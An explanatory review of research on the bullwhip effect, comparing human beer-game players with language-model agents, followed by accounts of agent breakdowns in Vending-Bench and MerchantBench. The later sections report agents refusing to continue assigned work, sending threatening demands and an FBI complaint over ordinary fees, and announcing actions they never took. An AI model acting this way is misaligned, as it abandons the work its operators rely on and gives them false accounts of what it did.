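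Industry figures also cannot settle whether the swings come from mistakes or from the causes Lee and his co-authors describe. Sterman reports that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, the output of consumer goods varied around its trend by 6.2%, and the output of raw and basic materials by 10%. Both explanations would predict the larger swings in materials. Sterman also doubts that real managers forget their own orders. He thinks the more likely problem is that in a market with many firms, nobody knows how much everyone else has on order. The answer matters in practice because training would help if the swings come from mistakes, while the causes Lee and his co-authors describe call for changes in contracts, prices and the information firms share.

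### Taking the rational causes away

*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) describes an experiment that removed the last rational cause by telling every player how demand was distributed. Each week customers bought between zero and eight cases, with every number equally likely, and the experimenters wrote this on a board that stayed in view. The 44 players, business undergraduates at the University of Minnesota, earned up to $25 depending on their team's cost. A run of high sales did not make later high sales more likely, so the best policy was a base-stock policy, and in theory there should have been no bullwhip.

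Players' orders swung even when there was no uncertainty about demand, so uncertainty may have contributed to the swings in the 1989 games but isn't necessary to produce them. In 27 of the 33 links between neighbouring stations (82%), the player further up the chain had the more variable orders. On average, players ordered 0.24 fewer cases for each extra case in stock, and only 0.03 fewer for each extra case already on order. Under the best policy, both figures would be 1. All 44 players gave less weight to stock on order than to stock on hand.

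Players in this version still faced random sales. In 2014, Croson, Donohue and colleagues removed that randomness too in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*. Customers bought four cases every week. The experimenters told the players this beforehand, and each player passed a quiz on it. The game began with no stock, no backlog and the right number of cases on the way. A team would have paid nothing if every member had ordered four cases every week.

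None of the ten teams managed it. Excluding two teams with extreme results, the median cost was $9,151 and the median β was 0.08. Factory players' orders peaked at 215 cases on average, although customers bought four. The wholesaler in one of the excluded teams ordered 30,000 cases in a single week.

Many players had worked out that everyone should order four, but they did not trust their teammates to do it, so they ordered a little extra as protection. About 72% of players ordered something other than four before anything unexpected had happened to them, and three-quarters of those ordered more. With no spare stock in the system, a retailer who orders six instead of four immediately puts the wholesaler in backlog. If the wholesaler reacts without counting the supply line, the swings begin. Croson and her colleagues call this danger *coordination risk*.

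Some players also hoarded. For about a fifth of players, the model fits better when it lets the desired stock or supply line rise as incoming orders jump or deliveries slow down. For the wholesaler who ordered 30,000 cases, this change raised the share of variation explained from under 5% to over 70%. Hoarding makes sense when several shops compete for scarce goods, as in the rationing example, but here each supplier had only one customer and the brewery could produce any amount.

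Distrust and hoarding help explain why the swings start and why some become extreme, but they cannot fully explain why players neglect the supply line. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, each person played alone, making investment decisions for a simulated economy with full information and no time limit. Those players also failed to allow for what they had already ordered, and they produced large cycles.

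### What rules, information and experience change

The 2014 study also tested remedies, with 40 players in each condition. In one condition, the experimenters publicly explained the base-stock policy, gave each player the right target, and explicitly told them to include outstanding orders. In another, they said nothing about the policy but started every player with 12 cases of stock.

| Condition | Typical variability of orders (standard deviation) | Median team cost | Median β |
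|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, known demand | 15.7 | $9,151 | 0.08 |
| Best policy announced | 5.4 | $3,396 | 0.10 |
| 12 cases of starting stock | 3.8 | $1,890 | 0.24 |

Both measures cut the swings, but neither clearly improved β, since the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Players who had just been told to count outstanding orders still mostly ignored them. Spare stock reduced costs more than the explanation did, even though holding it costs money, probably because a small surprise no longer pushed a player straight into backlog. Starting with no stock may also be why these teams did so much worse than the 1989 teams, which began with 12 cases and paid $2,028 over a shorter game.

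In another condition, each person played with three computer-run partners, knowing that the computers would follow the best policy. Nine of the 40 people then ordered four cases every week. The typical variability of a player's orders was 1.7, compared with 3.9 for human retailers in the basic version, who faced the same steady customer demand. But among the players whose rule the researchers could estimate, the median β was still only 0.14. If people neglected the supply line because worrying about their partners distracted them, β should have risen much more.

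Players may have reacted less strongly to shortages in the other three versions than in the basic one. The median α fell from 0.47 to between 0.24 and 0.28, although the statistical evidence for each drop is weak. A weaker reaction limits the damage from neglecting the supply line. When Croson and colleagues simulated the chain with the typical values from the basic version, lowering α alone from 0.47 to 0.28 cut the factory's first peak in orders from 16 cases to 10 and the total cost by 19%. However, players with a low β did not generally choose a low α to compensate.

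Sharing stock information helps some players much more than others. In the second part of their 2006 study, Croson and Donohue showed 44 new players a chart of everyone's stock and backlogs, updated each week. The variance of orders fell by 52% for distributors and 37% for factories, but by less than 10% for retailers and wholesalers. The share of links that amplified the swings fell from 82% to 69%. Since 42 of the 44 players still underweighted their supply line, the improvement probably came from those far from the customer seeing shortages develop below them and preparing for them. A firm with a limited budget for tracking stock might therefore track it in its shops first and share the figures with its factories.

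In *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) set out to repeat this test of shared information with teams at universities in Texas and Wisconsin. This was part of a project that repeated ten well-known experiments on business operations. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) reuse the project's data in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* and describe its results as in line with the original findings.

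There is less evidence on whether experience helps. Croson and Donohue ran their known-demand game with 20 members of a professional association of logistics managers. They discarded one team, which had the worst result, because its distributor and factory had colluded. Of the other 16 players, 15 underweighted the supply line. The swings grew in 75% of the links and by smaller factors than among students. But many of the managers already knew the game, and nobody paid them for doing well, so the comparison cannot show how much their work experience contributed. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI agents with student teams, cites two further studies in which students and managers got similar results.

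Repeated play may not solve the problem either. Croson and colleagues suggest that managers who have experienced wild swings may conclude that their partners are unreliable and build up protective stock even sooner, which would cause more swings.

### What players blame

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a wave in which demand climbed to a peak of 12 to 40 cases a week and then fell, sometimes to zero. Players at the distributor and the factory drew the largest waves. When he revealed that demand had risen once, to eight cases a week, and stayed there, many were shocked and some refused to believe it.

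Blaming the customers is an understandable mistake, since a player at the factory sees orders soar and then stop but cannot see the customers. But it leads players to the wrong remedy. When asked how they could do better, many wanted better forecasts of demand. A forecast would have helped a little with the step in week 5, but even a perfect one does not stop a player who ignores the supply line from ordering the same beer four times. Players who blame the customers also have little reason to re-examine their own ordering, which may be part of why players improve so little with experience.

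Customers in the 2014 experiment bought four cases every week, so players could not blame them and complained about their teammates instead. One factory player wrote that teammates' orders "would jump from 6 to 200 and back to 4". This was more accurate than blaming customers, since the teammates did order erratically. But most of the players who complained probably ordered in much the same way, because low values of β appeared at every station.

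### Ordering once, with no delay

People also misjudge orders when there is no delay and no partner. In the *newsvendor problem*, a seller orders once, before knowing demand, and cannot keep leftovers for the next day. Suppose a newspaper sells for $2 and demand is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. If a paper costs $0.50, adding one to the order is worthwhile as long as the chance of selling it is at least 25%, so the best order is 75. If it costs $1.50, the chance has to be at least 75%, so the best order is 25.

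According to Zhang and colleagues, Schweitzer and Cachon found in an experiment of this kind in 2000 that people order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. Both errors pull the order towards average demand, which is 50 in the example. This weakness is separate from the one in the beer game, because the seller has no outstanding orders to forget and no teammate to distrust. A player who learned to count outstanding orders could still have it. The error takes a larger share of profit when the margin is low. A seller who orders 60 high-profit papers instead of 75, or 40 low-profit papers instead of 25, loses an average of $2.25 a day. That is 4% of the best possible profit on the high-profit paper and 36% on the low-profit one.

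## Do AI agents make the same ordering errors as people?

Language models playing the beer game often vary their orders more the closer their position is to the factory, as people do. The causes differ between models. Some neglect goods in transit, while others seem to take them into account and still order in bursts. In a test published in November 2026, four current models kept their orders steadier than customer demand in normal conditions, and only one stopped doing so after a storm warning. The same agent can also do well in one run and badly in the next under the same conditions.

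### The same game thirty times

Long and colleagues put copies of one model in all four positions. Each week, each copy received figures for its stock, backlog, latest incoming order, previous order and last delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order. Customers bought four cases a week and then eight, as in Sterman's games. Each of the three models below played the 25-week game 30 times under identical conditions.

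| Model in all four positions | Average team cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

In a 20-week version, GPT-5 mini ran up average costs of $2,142, a third less than the $3,207 average for 11 student teams. But a few teams that lost control raised the students' average, and the median team's costs were $1,735, lower than GPT-5 mini's. The students' costs also varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 93% of the average, compared with 13% to 46% for the models. The student figures exclude a twelfth team that ran up $208,920.

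Variation between human teams isn't quite the same as variation between the model's runs, because each team had different students, whereas the model and its instructions stayed the same. A human team can't replay the game without remembering it, so there is no figure for how consistent one team would be. The variation between runs still matters to a firm that wants to hand its ordering to software, because the same software may incur twice the costs in one run as in another.

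### Separating the agent from the market

Long and colleagues call this instability the *agent bullwhip*. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary over the weeks of one game, while the agent bullwhip concerns how much the order for a given week varies between repeated games with identical demand. For example, if the factory's order in week 15 varies more between games than the retailer's, the chain has amplified its agents' inconsistency. The term also covers inconsistency that grows over the weeks at a single station.

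When demand changes between runs as well, the total variance of an order splits into two parts:

variance of orders = variance of the average order between demand patterns + average variance of orders within a demand pattern

The first part comes from the market and the second from the agent. Suppose an agent plays many games, half of them in a calm market and half in a busy one. In week 15 it orders six cases on average in the calm market, with a variance of 4, and ten in the busy market, with a variance of 12. The market's part is the variance of the two averages, which is 4. The agent's part is the average of the two variances within the markets, which is 8, or two-thirds of the total variance of 12. Long and colleagues call the growth of the agent's part towards the factory the *decision bullwhip*.

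If an agent overreacted in exactly the same way every time, it would have no variance within a demand pattern, and the split would count its overreaction entirely as the market's part. A small decision bullwhip therefore shows that an agent orders consistently, but not that it orders well.

To isolate the agents' effect on orders, Long and colleagues fixed customer demand at four cases every week and ran the supply chain repeatedly under identical conditions. Orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer and much more towards the factory and in later weeks. The people who faced constant demand in the 2014 experiment knew beforehand that it would be constant, whereas the agents' standard prompt includes no information about future demand.

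A simplified model in the same study shows why small inconsistencies grow. Each agent orders up to a target that varies randomly each week, with a standard deviation of one case. A target that is one case too high raises this week's order by one and lowers next week's by one, and the next station up treats both changes as real demand. If no agent revises its forecast, the factory's orders have a variance of 8. If every agent moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards each new order and aims to cover five weeks of demand, the variance is at least 183, a standard deviation of more than 13 cases. The model allows negative orders and assumes that deliveries always arrive on time, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict results in a game.

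A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent one. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but the variation between runs remained. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. A bad policy can't fully explain the variation, because applying it consistently would give the same orders every time. Their more convincing point is that voting reduces the randomness in each decision without removing it, and the chain amplifies what is left.

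### Do agents count what is already on order?

Sterman's players took account of about a third of their supply line on average. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested two pairs of models for the same error: DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. The second model in each pair reasons at length before answering, and the first does not. Customers bought a random number of cases between zero and eight, as in Croson and Donohue's 2006 experiment, and each team played 32 games of 20 weeks. Some teams had four copies of one model, while others had one reasoning model and three non-reasoning ones.

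Without shared information, orders grew more variable towards the factory in every type of team. The agents, including the reasoning models, also gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock. Reasoning lowered the total cost from 751 to 487 for the DeepSeek teams and from 642 to 567 for the GPT teams.

Putting one reasoning model in an otherwise basic team helped only when the model was the retailer. At the other three stations, the model's own costs fell but the chain's total rose. Jiang and colleagues describe this as self-interest. A simpler explanation is that each agent was instructed to minimise "the cost" and to decide based only on its own situation. Croson and Donohue, by contrast, had paid their human players according to the team's cost.

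*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also found a bullwhip effect in all five models tested: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-72B. Gemini amplified most, with standard-deviation ratios of 19 and 29, which correspond to variance ratios of about 370 and 820.

Newer models did much better when Joo and colleagues tested them over 40 simulated days, again with random demand from zero to eight. The researchers gave all four models the same ten demand sequences and set them to reason only briefly. In normal conditions, every model's orders at all four stations varied less on average than customer demand. Under the rule fitted to Sterman's players, the variance of the factory's orders was 3.8 times that of customer demand.

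| Decision-maker | Share of the supply line counted | Extra cost compared with a base-stock policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 77% |
| Rule fitted to Sterman's players | 34% | 116% |

The ranges cover the four stations. Three of the models neglect the supply line as people do, but less severely. Sonnet 5.5 neglects it more severely than people do, and at two stations it ordered more when more was already on the way. It avoided a bullwhip because it hardly reacted to shortages, correcting less than a tenth of any gap in its stock each day, compared with about a quarter for Sterman's players. Its high cost came mainly from holding too much stock. An agent can neglect its supply line without causing large swings, so checking only for the bullwhip effect would miss the error.

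The improvement since 2025 may reflect changes in the instructions as well as better models. Joo and colleagues told every agent how demand was distributed and gave it a daily figure for its supply line. Some agents in the other studies had less information.

### Ordering in bursts

Swings can also arise in agents that seem to count their supply line. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) adapts a classroom game about factory management into a chain of four companies: a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. An order normally arrives three periods after the company places it. Each company starts with $2,500 and 24 units, and pays $1 a period for every unit in storage. It can't order more than it can pay for, or more than 60 units at a time. Unlike in the beer game, customers don't wait if nothing is in stock, and a company that fills less than 90% of its orders is disqualified.

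Three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, each played six 12-period games. The games used three demand sequences, in which customers bought about 12 units per period, give or take three. Each sequence was played with and without a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three periods. Each model made 288 decisions in total.

All three models amplified swings in demand, with the variance of orders 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. The main cause was batching, especially for DeepSeek and Luna, which ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions. One Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. Orders carried no fixed cost that would have justified batching. The agents often wrote that current stock and incoming shipments should cover demand, which suggests that they counted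 the goods in transit and waited until they needed a large delivery.

Amar compared the models with two scripted rules. The first, which orders exactly what the customer ordered, produced almost no amplification without the fire. The second, an order-up-to rule that revises its forecast each period, produced an amplification ratio of about 6 at the retailer and 41 at the supplier. DeepSeek amplified more than the second rule at every station. But that rule is a lenient standard, because revising forecasts in response to random variation in demand creates a bullwhip effect, as Lee and his co-authors showed in 1997.

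The companies could also post public messages, and the rules banned side payments. Most messages shared orders, stock levels or forecasts, and a keyword search found no offer of a side payment. The game has no way to transfer money, and the agents knew that the software recorded violations, so this is weak evidence of what they would do unobserved. In 864 decisions, the software blocked nine orders for breaking the rules, nearly all because the company couldn't afford them.

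Amar reports that in the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests and 8 of Luna's failed for technical reasons, such as a limit on requests per minute. The software recorded each failure as an order for zero units and a broken rule, which made the agents look more erratic and more prone to breaking rules than they were. Amar then repeated both models' games. The ratio at Luna's factory was 6.9 in one run and 113.4 in the other, even though demand and the fire were the same and no requests failed in either round. In another game, the ratio at the supplier went from 8.0 to 134.2. Judging by the second round alone, the fire multiplied the swings at Luna's factory by about six, but in the first round it made hardly any difference.

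Two findings held in the repeat: DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand at every station, and DeepSeek amplified it more than the forecasting rule did. GLM played only once. Student teams are due to play with the same rules and events, which will allow a direct comparison with people.

### Similar on average, but less extreme

Jiang and colleagues compare their agents' results with those of the student teams in Texas and Wisconsin from the 2023 replication. The table gives the variance of a player's orders, and the variance of customer demand was about 6.7.

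| Players | Median | Mean | Median with shared stock information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Texas | 20.5 | 8,434 | 17.6 |
| Students in Wisconsin | 30.9 | 1,148 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 39.4 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 58.5 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 29.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 31.4 | 11.9 |

Judged by the median, the two basic models behave much like students, and the reasoning models are steadier. The means are very different because a few students placed enormous orders, like the wholesaler in 2014 who ordered 30,000 cases, and no agent in these games ordered nearly that much.

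Zhang and colleagues found the same narrowness in a broader test of 11 models on nine well-known experiments on business decisions. The models included GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, all without extended reasoning. For each experiment, they checked whether the models reproduced the main effect and whether their answers varied as much as people's. They measured the difference in spread with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the models' answers would have to move, on average, to match the human pattern.

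The models often made the same errors as people. All 11 overreacted to recent changes when forecasting in a stable market and underreacted in an unstable one. Nine of the 11 ordered too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one in the newsvendor problem. But their answers clustered around a few values and varied much less than people's. For Llama 70B, this narrower spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance between its answers and people's in the beer game. A planner who used such agents to simulate customers or suppliers would miss the rare, extreme orders that cause most of the damage.

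In the beer game, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the finding that sharing stock information reduces swings. The other models' failure to do so doesn't clearly set them apart from people, because the human groups listed by Jiang and colleagues would also have missed the statistical standard that Zhang and colleagues applied. That standard was a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a hundred tries. The human p-values were 0.028 in the original 2006 experiment, 0.048 in Wisconsin and 0.221 in Texas.

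In AIM-Bench, Zhao and colleagues measured individual models' errors in the newsvendor problem with an anchoring factor, which is 0 when a model orders the best amount and 1 when it orders average demand. In the newspaper example from the previous section, average demand is 50 and the best order for the high-profit paper is 75. GPT-4.1's factor of 0.405 corresponds to an order of about 65. GPT-4o, at 1, would order 50, and DeepSeek-V3, at 1.375, would order about 41, which is below average demand even though the best order is above it. Unlike people, the models rarely adjusted their orders toward the previous day's demand.

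Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring but had the worst bullwhip effect of the five models. An agent that solves a one-off ordering problem may still fail once delays and other companies are involved, so a buyer can learn little about how it handles one from a test of the other.

### Stocking up for a storm

Joo and colleagues also gave their agents a warning that might be wrong. In their chain, goods travel from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, then to a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17 to day 19. On day 15, the forecast rises to 70% or falls to 30%. An order takes four days to arrive, so once the warning is given, only orders the importer places on day 11 or 12 can get through before a closure.

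The lowest-cost rule tested had the importer build up enough extra stock to cover only half of the expected shortage, about three units under the first warning, while the other companies carried on as usual. It saved only about 6 units of cost out of a total of around 650. If the retailer and wholesaler also stock up, they draw goods away from the importer just before its deliveries stop.

The agents at these two stations stocked up anyway, though GPT-6.1 Terra's hardly did. When the second forecast pointed to a closure, a chain that buffered the full expected shortage ordered 14 extra units in total. Terra's chain ordered 12.5 extra units, Sol's 25.7, Sonnet's 33.1 and Opus's 46.8. The warning raised each chain's average cost, by 17 for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet did worse with the warning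 on all ten demand sequences.

Sonnet's loss was much larger than its stockpiling alone can explain. It placed most of its extra orders too late to arrive before the closure and ordered even more while the port was shut. Its wholesaler also depleted the stock of the importer, whose backlog tripled in the runs where the forecast worsened and the port then closed. Joo and colleagues note that Sonnet also gave the least weight to its supply line. With only four models, this at most suggests that the underweighting and the loss are related.

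The behaviour resembles some people's hoarding in the 2014 beer game, which also made little sense. But no human players have faced these warnings. Joo and colleagues represent people with a 1989 formula that doesn't react to forecasts, so their study can't show whether people would stock up more or less than the agents did.

### Why would a model neglect an order?

Limited attention is a plausible cause in people, who may forget beer they ordered three weeks ago when they face an empty shelf and an impatient customer. This explanation fits an agent less well, because its instructions are short and, in the typhoon study, state the supply line as a number every day, so the information is still in its context window. The agent may instead misread its situation, for example by failing to connect the figure for goods on order with the shortage it is trying to fix. It may also imitate its training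 data, since descriptions of people over-ordering in the beer game have been in print for decades.

The error can arise without human attention and without published examples, which counts against imitation as the only cause. Jiang and colleagues also trained two sets of software agents by trial and error inside the game. These agents aren't language models and weren't trained on text, yet both sets gave too little weight to goods on order and produced a bullwhip. With a simple rule that tracked recent demand, neither effect was statistically significant.

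Some of the agents' neglect of stock on order may be sensible. The standard test assumes that a case on order counts as much as a case in stock, which is true if deliveries are reliable. When an agent's supplier orders erratically and keeps running out, a case on order may come weeks late, so the agent has some reason to discount it. Giving each agent a perfectly reliable supplier would show how much of the neglect remains. Croson and colleagues ran nearly this test with people in 2014, by giving them computer-run partners, and most of the neglect remained.

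Researchers could test for imitation by giving the same model two versions of the game, one named and one disguised. Long and colleagues begin their instructions by telling the agent that it is playing the Beer Distribution Game, while Joo and colleagues never name the game. But the two studies used different models and demand patterns, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the name. Joo and colleagues also kept the four companies, the 12 units of starting stock and the usual costs, which a model might recognise. A better disguise would change the goods, the numbers and the length of the chain. If the agents then counted more of their supply line, imitation would be a likely cause of their undercounting in the named version.

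Joo and colleagues propose a different test for misreading, in which each agent is shown its *inventory position*, the stock on hand plus the supply line, less any backlog. An agent that had failed to combine these figures should then order correctly at once. Long and colleagues report that this kind of information brought little benefit and often made the swings worse, but they give no cost figures for this condition.

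The most direct comparison with people would be to tell agents the best policy, as the 2014 experiment told its participants, who still ignored most of their outstanding orders. If agents followed the policy as soon as they received it, their error would come from not knowing the method, and a sentence in the prompt could correct it. The analogy with people would be much stronger if agents also continued to ignore most of their outstanding orders.

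Some evidence suggests that the wording of an agent's instructions strongly affects how it orders. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, told agents to be cautious, neutral or willing to take risks, and had them play 24 weeks with random demand. The cautious agents over-ordered to avoid running out and produced by far the largest swings, while the neutral ones stayed fairly steady. A model's results in the beer game therefore also reflect the instructions it was given.

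### What steadied the orders

Most of the evidence on reducing these errors concerns sharing stock information, and the results conflict. Sharing it reduced the variance of orders in all four of Jiang and colleagues' single-model teams, and cut one of Qwen2.5's bullwhip ratios in AIM-Bench from 13.8 to 4.5. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect in only two of 11 models. Part of the benefit in Jiang and colleagues' experiment may come from the instructions, because the agents that received the information were also told to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others were told to consider only their own situation. In AIM-Bench, GPT-4o used the extra information to copy its partners' orders, which is a poor way to manage stock even though it brought the bullwhip ratio close to zero.

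Telling every agent what customers bought that week worked more consistently. In Long and colleagues' tests, it lowered costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for the older GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with the additions than with the single figure. A report written for a firm's human managers may therefore not help its agents.

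A limit on spending also helped, cutting costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game, it lowered the average cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%. The limit works whatever the cause of a large order, because it blocks the order itself. But Long and colleagues set it at twice what customers would buy over the whole game, a figure a real firm doesn't know in advance. A limit set too low would stop an agent from responding to a real rise in demand.

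Further training brought the largest improvement. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play many games with random demand and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. One shared model learned from the experience of all four stations. The average cost in the standard game fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of the worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. When they trained a separate model for each station on that station's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent firms that each train their own agent could get the same result, since they rarely share cost figures with suppliers.

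In Zhao and colleagues' test of the newsvendor problem, asking Qwen2.5 to reflect before answering reduced its anchoring factor from 0.70 to 0.26. For the high-profit newspaper, that would raise the order from about 58 to 69, when the best order is 75.

There is less evidence about negotiation. Joo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents that negotiated with one another reduced the bullwhip effect. In MANGO Arena, the companies posted hundreds of messages about their stock and plans and still amplified demand. Every game had the message board, though, so it is unclear whether they would have done better or worse without it. Amar plans to rerun the games without the board.

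## How do agents lose track of a business they are running?

The agents in the ordering games made expensive mistakes but kept playing. In the first Vending-Bench, agents often stopped running the business, usually after misreading a delivery date. Backlund and Petersson tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, now several generations old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth at $2,218, followed by o3-mini at $907. Four of the nine averaged less than their starting $500, and every model had at least one run that ended below that amount. Even Sonnet and o3-mini each had a run in which they sold nothing.

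### From a late delivery to the FBI

In a typical breakdown, the agent assumed on the morning an order was due that the goods had already arrived, and told its sub-agent to fill the machine. The goods could still come later that day, but they were not yet in the storeroom, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent had counted goods in transit as stock on hand, which is the opposite of ignoring the supply line. It could have waited for the delivery e-mail or checked the storeroom again that afternoon. Instead, it came up with another cause for the error and tried to fix that.

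In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent blamed its problems on a system failure. It looked for a support team that did not exist and sent urgent e-mails to company executives. Under the bankruptcy rule, a run ends after ten days without paying the fee, but the agent thought it ended after ten days without sales, so it wrote that it had less than 24 hours left. It then announced that it was closing the business.

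The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee. The agent thought the business was closed, so it treated the fee as theft and reported it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. When the harness reminded it to use its tools, it replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could handle the matter. It kept refusing until the run ended at message 1,076. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

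Most of these steps make sense if one accepts the step before. For example, it would be improper to charge fees to a closed business. The agent erred by building on its first conclusion without going back to check whether the goods had arrived.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom only once, shortly before a delivery came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second. By then the goods were already in its storeroom, but it was demanding $30,926.50, including $272.50 for them.

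o3-mini's worst run began with the same misreading but ended more quietly. After trying to find someone who could solve the problem, the agent began to write that it would now move to the next day, without calling the tool that does so. The harness sent its standard reminder, and the agent made the same announcement again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Each announcement also stayed in the context window as an example for the next one, so the repetition may have sustained itself.

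A few runs recovered, including one in which Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later, it was writing messages begging for something else to do, and it then began a story about itself in the third person. In the story, the agent rereads an old e-mail and notices that the supplier sent it after the failed attempt to restock. Gemini then told its sub-agent to fill the machine and made some sales, ending a breakdown that had lasted over 800 messages.

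Such recoveries were rare in Vending-Bench. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reports that in other long tasks, too, most agents have little ability to detect and undo a mistake once they have built on it.

### Four kinds of drift

The agents in these runs drifted in four respects: their beliefs about the state of the business, the goal they pursued, their policy for pursuing it, and how much they did. The table gives an example of each from 2025 and another from MerchantBench, the simulated online store that Shi and colleagues tested in 2026.

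| What drifted | Vending-Bench, 2025 | MerchantBench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars, with about half its money left | Qwen3.7-Max took day 285 for the last day and stopped filling empty listings with 83 days to go |
| Goal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up selling to pursue a criminal complaint | Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store could not recover, and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows |
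| Policy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed its site for poor sales and looked into permits for another one, when the real problem was an unstocked machine | Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322 |
| Effort | o3-mini went through long spells of only waiting for the next day | Qwen3.7-Max was active in 68% of its decision windows early in the year and 23% by the end |

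One kind of drift often leads to another. In the run where the agent wrote to the FBI, a false belief about a delivery changed its goal, and it then stopped doing business. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced its product range because it wrongly inferred that the remaining products would attract more customers, but each product in MerchantBench has its own demand. Opus also kept detailed notes in these tests, marking its theories as validated or rejected, and such notes can preserve mistakes.

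The same model can also follow a good policy in one run and drift from it in another. In its best Vending-Bench run, Sonnet followed one routine throughout, tracking each product's stock and average daily sales, and identified that sales were higher at weekends.

An agent can correct a mistake without changing the policy that caused it. Shi, Li and colleagues describe a run of the 20-machine AutoVend simulation in which GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when the warehouse held only three. After the simulation rejected the requests, the agent sent the three units to one site. Five days later it repeated the same four impossible requests and the same correction.

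Some agents may never have had a consistent policy, rather than drifting away from one. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models run a simulated supermarket with 96 products for up to 180 days. In each model's best run, the agent checked or changed something about only one to eight products a day, although a day's sales could span more than 30. GPT-5.5 returned within a week to 44% of the products it had acted on, compared with 99% for a hand-written policy with access to hidden data. These averages cover whole runs, so they can't show whether the agents became less attentive over time or neglected most products from the start.

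The evidence on effort is also mixed. Backlund and Petersson found that all their models used tools much less per day after about day 120, but they attribute much of the decline in the top two models' averages to fewer runs still being in progress. Individual runs are better evidence. Around day 150, o3-mini went through long periods of little activity while the fee reduced its net worth. All MerchantBench runs cover the full year, so runs ending early cannot explain the decline in activity it found in several models.

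Less activity doesn't always mean worse management. With a bare harness, GPT-5.6 Sol used the store's tools in at least 99% of its decision windows over every 30-day period. With a richer harness, that share fell as low as 66%, but the agent finished with about 53,000 yuan, compared with 41,000 with the bare harness. A less active agent may have stopped managing the store, or it may have found a way to manage it with less work.

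### Was memory to blame?

An agent may break down because the model overlooks something important in a long context, or because the harness deletes it when the context window is full. Backlund and Petersson tested the first explanation by comparing the day each model's window filled up with the day the model stopped selling.

| Model | Average net worth | Window full (day) | Sales stop (day) | Difference |
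|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The text stops growing once the context window is full, but Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average. If the growing length had caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped while the window was still filling. The day the window filled and the day sales stopped were also only weakly correlated, at 0.167 on a scale from −1 to 1. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing length cannot be the only cause. In their summary, they go further and suggest that the breakdowns do not stem from memory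 limits at all.

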